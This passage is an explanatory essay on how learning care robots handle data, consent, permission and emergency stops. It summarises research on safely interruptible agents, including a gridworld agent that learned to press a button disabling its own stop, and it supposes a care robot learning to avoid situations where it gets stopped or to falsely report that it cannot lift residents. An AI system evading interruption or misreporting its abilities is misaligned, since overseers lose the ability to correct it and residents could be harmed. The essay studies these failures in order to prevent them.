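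Stopping isn't always safe. An emergency stop may cut the power at once or after bringing the robot to a controlled halt. Either is usually fine for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that needs power to balance could fall on the person who pressed the button. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for such robots. A jet in a dive can't stop safely, so Auto GCAS has to fly it instead.

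A robot that cuts the power to a hob raises a different problem, because stopping the robot doesn't turn the hob back on. The emergency stop on the robot's back would halt only its arm and wheels.

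## How the choices affect one another as the robot learns

When a robot learns, the recordings people allow, the answers they give and the times they stop it can all shape the next version of its policy, so choices about data, consent, permission and override affect one another. If its behaviour never changed, its owner could make those choices more or less separately.

### Consent when the robot chooses what to record

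For consent to be specific, the manufacturer has to know in advance what the robot will record and why. Su (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects*, describes a robot for which this is nearly impossible, because it can change which features it uses and add new categories of object. It might start by telling objects apart by shape and weight, then look for other evidence, such as colour, if those aren't enough. In Su's experiments, recognition accuracy rose from 42% to 85% when the robot could change which features it used.

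Su doesn't discuss consent, but suppose the kitchen robot keeps getting in the way of the owner's mother and learns to use her gait to predict where she will turn. It now collects data on how she walks, which may be health data, although she agreed only to images for avoiding obstacles.

A request for consent to "anything that helps the robot learn" is hardly specific. The manufacturer could instead set a fixed list of sensors, rooms and purposes, and have the robot ask before going beyond it. This protects people better but restricts learning, because the robot can't discover that gait is useful without measuring it. As a compromise, the robot could search freely through recordings of paid volunteers, then ask the household only about features that proved useful.

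### What refusals remove from the data

Strict consent also changes who the robot works well for. Suppose ten of the 40 residents in a care home refuse to let a delivery robot save recordings. If the refusals were random, the robot would lose a quarter of its data and probably little else. But residents who need help with washing and dressing may be the most likely to refuse, and many of them use wheelchairs, so the robot may learn less about moving around wheelchairs.

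Suppose eight of the ten people who refuse use wheelchairs, compared with two of the 30 who agree. The robot has had little practice around wheelchairs, so it completes 70% of deliveries to people who use them and 95% of deliveries to everyone else. Its success rate is then about 93% among those who agreed and 75% among those who refused. The developer sees only the first figure, because calculating the second would require the recordings that people refused.

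A robot that asks for help in unfamiliar situations will ask more often in the rooms of residents who refused recording. If a remote operator answers, those residents will have a stranger looking through the robot's cameras more often than anyone else. The home could send a carer instead, and staff could count failed deliveries by hand. Volunteers in wheelchairs could supply some of the missing training data.

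### Whose corrections count

Developers use takeovers in different ways. The method in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) gives more weight to what the person did and less to what the robot did just before the takeover. RLIF, as *UniIntervene* summarises it, gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) uses no reward function, so the person's interventions are the robot's only indication of what she wants.

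Whoever is allowed to take over from the robot decides what counts as a mistake. A carer in a hurry might take over whenever the robot waits for a resident to do up her own buttons. The robot would then learn not to wait, though the resident would have taught it to wait. If the carer corrects it 30 times a week and the resident three times, about 91% of the corrections reflect the carer's priorities.

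This worry is realistic because the supervisors in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot stalled, and they often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from the other side. Both strategies could work, so a correction may reflect a person's habits as much as the robot's error.

Silence is even harder to interpret. Suppose a robot with a veto window announces 100 actions, 30 of which its owner doesn't want. She is out most of the day, so she notices only one announcement in ten and vetoes three actions. If the software counts silence as approval, it will estimate that 3% of its actions are unwanted instead of 30%. With the payoffs used earlier for the lasagne, the robot should ask at 30% but act without asking at 3%, so it would stop asking just because she was out. To avoid this, the software should record silence as no answer.

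### Why a robot may learn to avoid being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry in a box for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it gets nothing. A trip outside then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry and still wants the boxes brought in.

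Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. After each action, two standard rules update the robot's estimate of what that action is worth, using the reward it received plus the value of what comes next:

- **Q-learning** uses the value of the best next action.
- **Sarsa** uses the value of the next action the robot actually takes.

Going outside earns no reward in itself. The robot's next action is either carrying a box, for a reward of 1, or standing still because of the shutdown, for a reward of 0. Q-learning uses the higher of the two, so it values going outside at 1 (ignoring the usual small discount for later rewards). Sarsa averages over what happens, so it values going outside at 0.5.

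Orseau and Armstrong prove that the bias from interruptions disappears over time with Q-learning but not, in general, with Sarsa. A small change fixes Sarsa by making it update, after an interruption, with an action the robot's own policy would have chosen. MIRI's *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016) explains that the aim is for a robot to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

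The result depends on treating the shutdown as a change to the robot's action. If the software records that the robot stood still in the rain, the value of carrying stays at 1. If it records that the robot tried to carry a box and got no reward, that value falls to 0.5, and even a robot using Q-learning will choose to stay indoors.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had to adjust their code for this reason in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. They trained two programs in a simulated warehouse where the robot was stopped in a corridor half the time, unless it pressed a button that disabled the stop. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from the behaviour it is following, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, ignored it.

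The proof for Q-learning also assumes that:

- there are finitely many situations, and the robot can get from any one to any other
- rewards are bounded, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate
- the robot keeps trying every action in every situation.

The first assumption fails in a kitchen as soon as a glass breaks. The third assumption requires the stop button to fail occasionally, because otherwise the robot might never try the actions that people prevent. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong propose, the chance that a press of the button fails is *c*/log *t* after the robot has taken *t* steps, where *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps. A smaller *c* makes failures rarer but slows the robot's exploration.

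Nobody should sell an emergency stop that sometimes fails. But if people always stop the robot in some situation and the stop always works, the robot can't find out what would have happened next. It keeps its initial estimate of the outcome's value, and if that estimate is low, the robot may still avoid the situation. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly, as A2C does, can be made safe to interrupt.

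Simpler fixes have problems of their own. A developer could delete every interrupted run, but if carers stop a robot whenever it is about to spill a drink, and this happens in 20 of 100 deliveries, deleting those runs leaves 80 perfect deliveries and no evidence of a problem. Pausing learning when someone presses the button may not help either. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that if the press ends the trial, the robot still collects less reward in total. It proposes switching the robot to a simulation in which the task appears to continue.

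Rewarding interventions can cause the opposite problem. *Q-OIL* gives a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene, so that the robot explores them. An ordinary learning rule would pass some of this bonus back to the actions that led to the takeover, and the robot could learn to get into trouble. *Q-OIL* avoids this by keeping a second value estimate without the bonus and using it for everything that follows an action.

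### When the robot should learn from a stop

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and that interruptions have nothing to do with the task. The second assumption holds when someone stops a robot because it is raining. But if a carer stops a robot because it is squeezing someone's arm, the robot should learn from the interruption. A single stop button doesn't distinguish "not now" from "you're doing it wrong", so somebody has to record the reason afterwards.

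Even a stop that means "wrong" doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a program stopped a simulated lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF, which rewards only avoiding stops, the lander learned to stay away from the ground. Similarly, a care robot could learn to wait in the corridor if carers stop it for moving quickly near residents.

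Their remedy, RIFT, penalises both stops and departures from the policy the robot started with. If that policy already had some landing ability, the lander learned to land. If it had been trained only to avoid stops, RIFT made no meaningful difference. The supervisors in these experiments were all programs, so the results don't show how well RIFT works with people, who are less consistent.

*Parenting* (2019) trains a simulated robot on a person's choices between short clips of its behaviour. The robot loses nothing by being stopped, because it isn't collecting reward, and the person is unlikely to prefer a clip in which it disables the stop. This protection is weaker for behaviour that nobody sees in a clip.

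### Permission for a policy that has changed

A nurse who lets a robot deliver drinks alone relies on what she has seen it do. Retraining replaces the policy she saw with a new one that can be worse, as happened with Mirchandani and colleagues' robots after their second round of practice.

Frequent updates also leave little time to gather evidence about each version. After 300 lifts without a failure, staff can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the manufacturer updates the policy every week and the robot does 40 lifts a week, each version completes only 40 lifts. Even if none of them fail, staff can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 7%. Evidence from earlier versions is still useful, but how useful depends on what the update changed.

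The rule for when a robot asks for help can go out of date too. KnowNo's threshold, for example, is based on how confident one model was in the right answers. If retraining makes the model more confident without making it more accurate, the robot will ask too rarely. Oitzman describes how this changes the job of a test engineer, who has to assess the safety of the learning process as well as the robot's current performance.

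### ARC's grants and automatic demotion

In *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) propose tying a robot's permission to its recent record. The proposal has three layers: a benchmark tests the AI model, an independent body assesses the whole robot, and the site operator then authorises it for particular work.

Each authorisation, or grant, covers one robot, one type of task and one site. A grant to deliver meals in one care home therefore does not permit the robot to deliver them in another, or to lift anyone. Each grant has an autonomy level from A0, where a person drives the robot, to A5, where it has no supervision or limits. No robot can currently qualify for A5. Other features of the grant limit how high the level can be.

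| Feature | Setting | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| | Clinical actions | A1 |
| Learning | None, or only tested updates | A4 |
| | Learns on site | A3 |
| | Learns from a whole fleet | A2, unless each site controls its updates |

A meal robot in a care home would start at A2, supervised work. To reach A3, where it works alone under set conditions, it would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and no unresolved incidents involving a near miss or an injury. It would also need to use its fallback procedure correctly 98% of the time. In that procedure, it secures whatever it is holding, announces the problem, withdraws, notifies someone and waits.

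If the robot later fails to meet its conditions, the grant is automatically suspended and drops one level. A minor injury or near miss also suspends the grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, ends the grant. Automatic demotion is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because staff who have come to depend on a robot may be slow to restrict it.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds. Their main evidence is a Google DeepMind benchmark. They report that every leading model tested in 2025 violated at least 30% of the safety constraints in the benchmark's hardest setting. This result is a good reason to test more than the model, but it doesn't show that 400 hours is enough or that the caps prevent injuries. The scoring method for the second layer is also unfinished.

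The limit of one intervention in 400 hours is a weak test. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs an average of two in that time has a 41% chance of passing, and one that needs an average of four has a 9% chance. The limit also gives people in a home who want the higher level a reason not to intervene, or not to record their interventions.

### One care robot, four tasks

The table is an illustration, not a tested design. It assumes a care-home resident who can make her own decisions.

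| Task | Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | Data | The robot practises with plastic cups in a closed room | Spills do little harm |
| | Consent | It asks before saving any images | It needs an image only briefly to find a cup |
| | Permission | It acts on her request and asks only if the request is unclear | She can send back the wrong cup |
| | Override | She can stop it, and it stops itself only to avoid a collision | Fetching a cup justifies nothing stronger |
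| Night monitoring | Data | Actors stage falls in a mock bedroom | Real falls are rare, and nobody should cause one |
| | Consent | She agrees separately to heat and depth sensors and can withdraw | They are less intrusive than video |
| | Permission | It announces a call to the nurse, then calls unless she objects within 20 seconds | An unconscious person can't approve |
| | Override | A clear "no" cancels the call | She may only be looking for her slippers |
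| Lifting | Data | Carers demonstrate on a weighted dummy, and engineers test each update | A failed attempt could injure her |
| | Consent | She and the carer agree before it saves a recording, and she gets the lift either way | Refusing shouldn't cost her any care |
| | Permission | She and the carer both approve each lift | She knows what hurts, and the carer can check the sling |
| | Override | Either can stop it, and it then holds her or lowers her slowly | Cutting the power could drop her |
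| Medication | Data | Engineers use staged handovers, and it learns nothing from her refusals | It might otherwise learn to offer tablets when she is drowsy |
| | Consent | Staff use its log for her care, but training on the log needs her explicit consent | The log is health data |
| | Permission | A nurse approves each dose, and she decides whether to take it | The nurse knows the prescription, and she knows the side effects |
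| | Override | It can withhold a dose that it has logged as taken until a nurse checks | A second dose could harm her, but the log may be wrong |

The heat and depth sensors follow Eide and Holt's own care-home example, which restricts ordinary video to diagnosing faults.

Now suppose the home changes one setting and lets the robot learn from every real lift instead of waiting for tested updates. The robot then has to save recordings of those lifts, so it learns mainly from residents who consent. If heavier or frailer residents refuse recording more often, the robot will still lift them, but with a policy that has adapted to other people's bodies.

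Each time a carer stops the robot, the stop also becomes training data. If stops lower the robot's reward, it may learn to report that it can't lift the residents whose lifts carers stop most often. Carers would have to record why they stopped it, and the home would have to decide whether a resident saying "that hurts" counts as much as a carer taking over. The force limit and the slow lowering would have to stay outside the part of the software that learns, so that training couldn't weaken them.

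Permission changes too, because the resident and her carer would be approving lifts by a policy that may have changed since yesterday. Staff could test each new version on the dummy, but if the policy changed every day, these test lifts might take more of their time than lifting residents. They would probably save the changes for a monthly update, which is close to the original setting.

ARC's caps wouldn't require any of this. On-site learning caps a robot at A3, but physical assistance already caps this one at A2, so its level would stay the same even though the way it lifts could now change from day to day.
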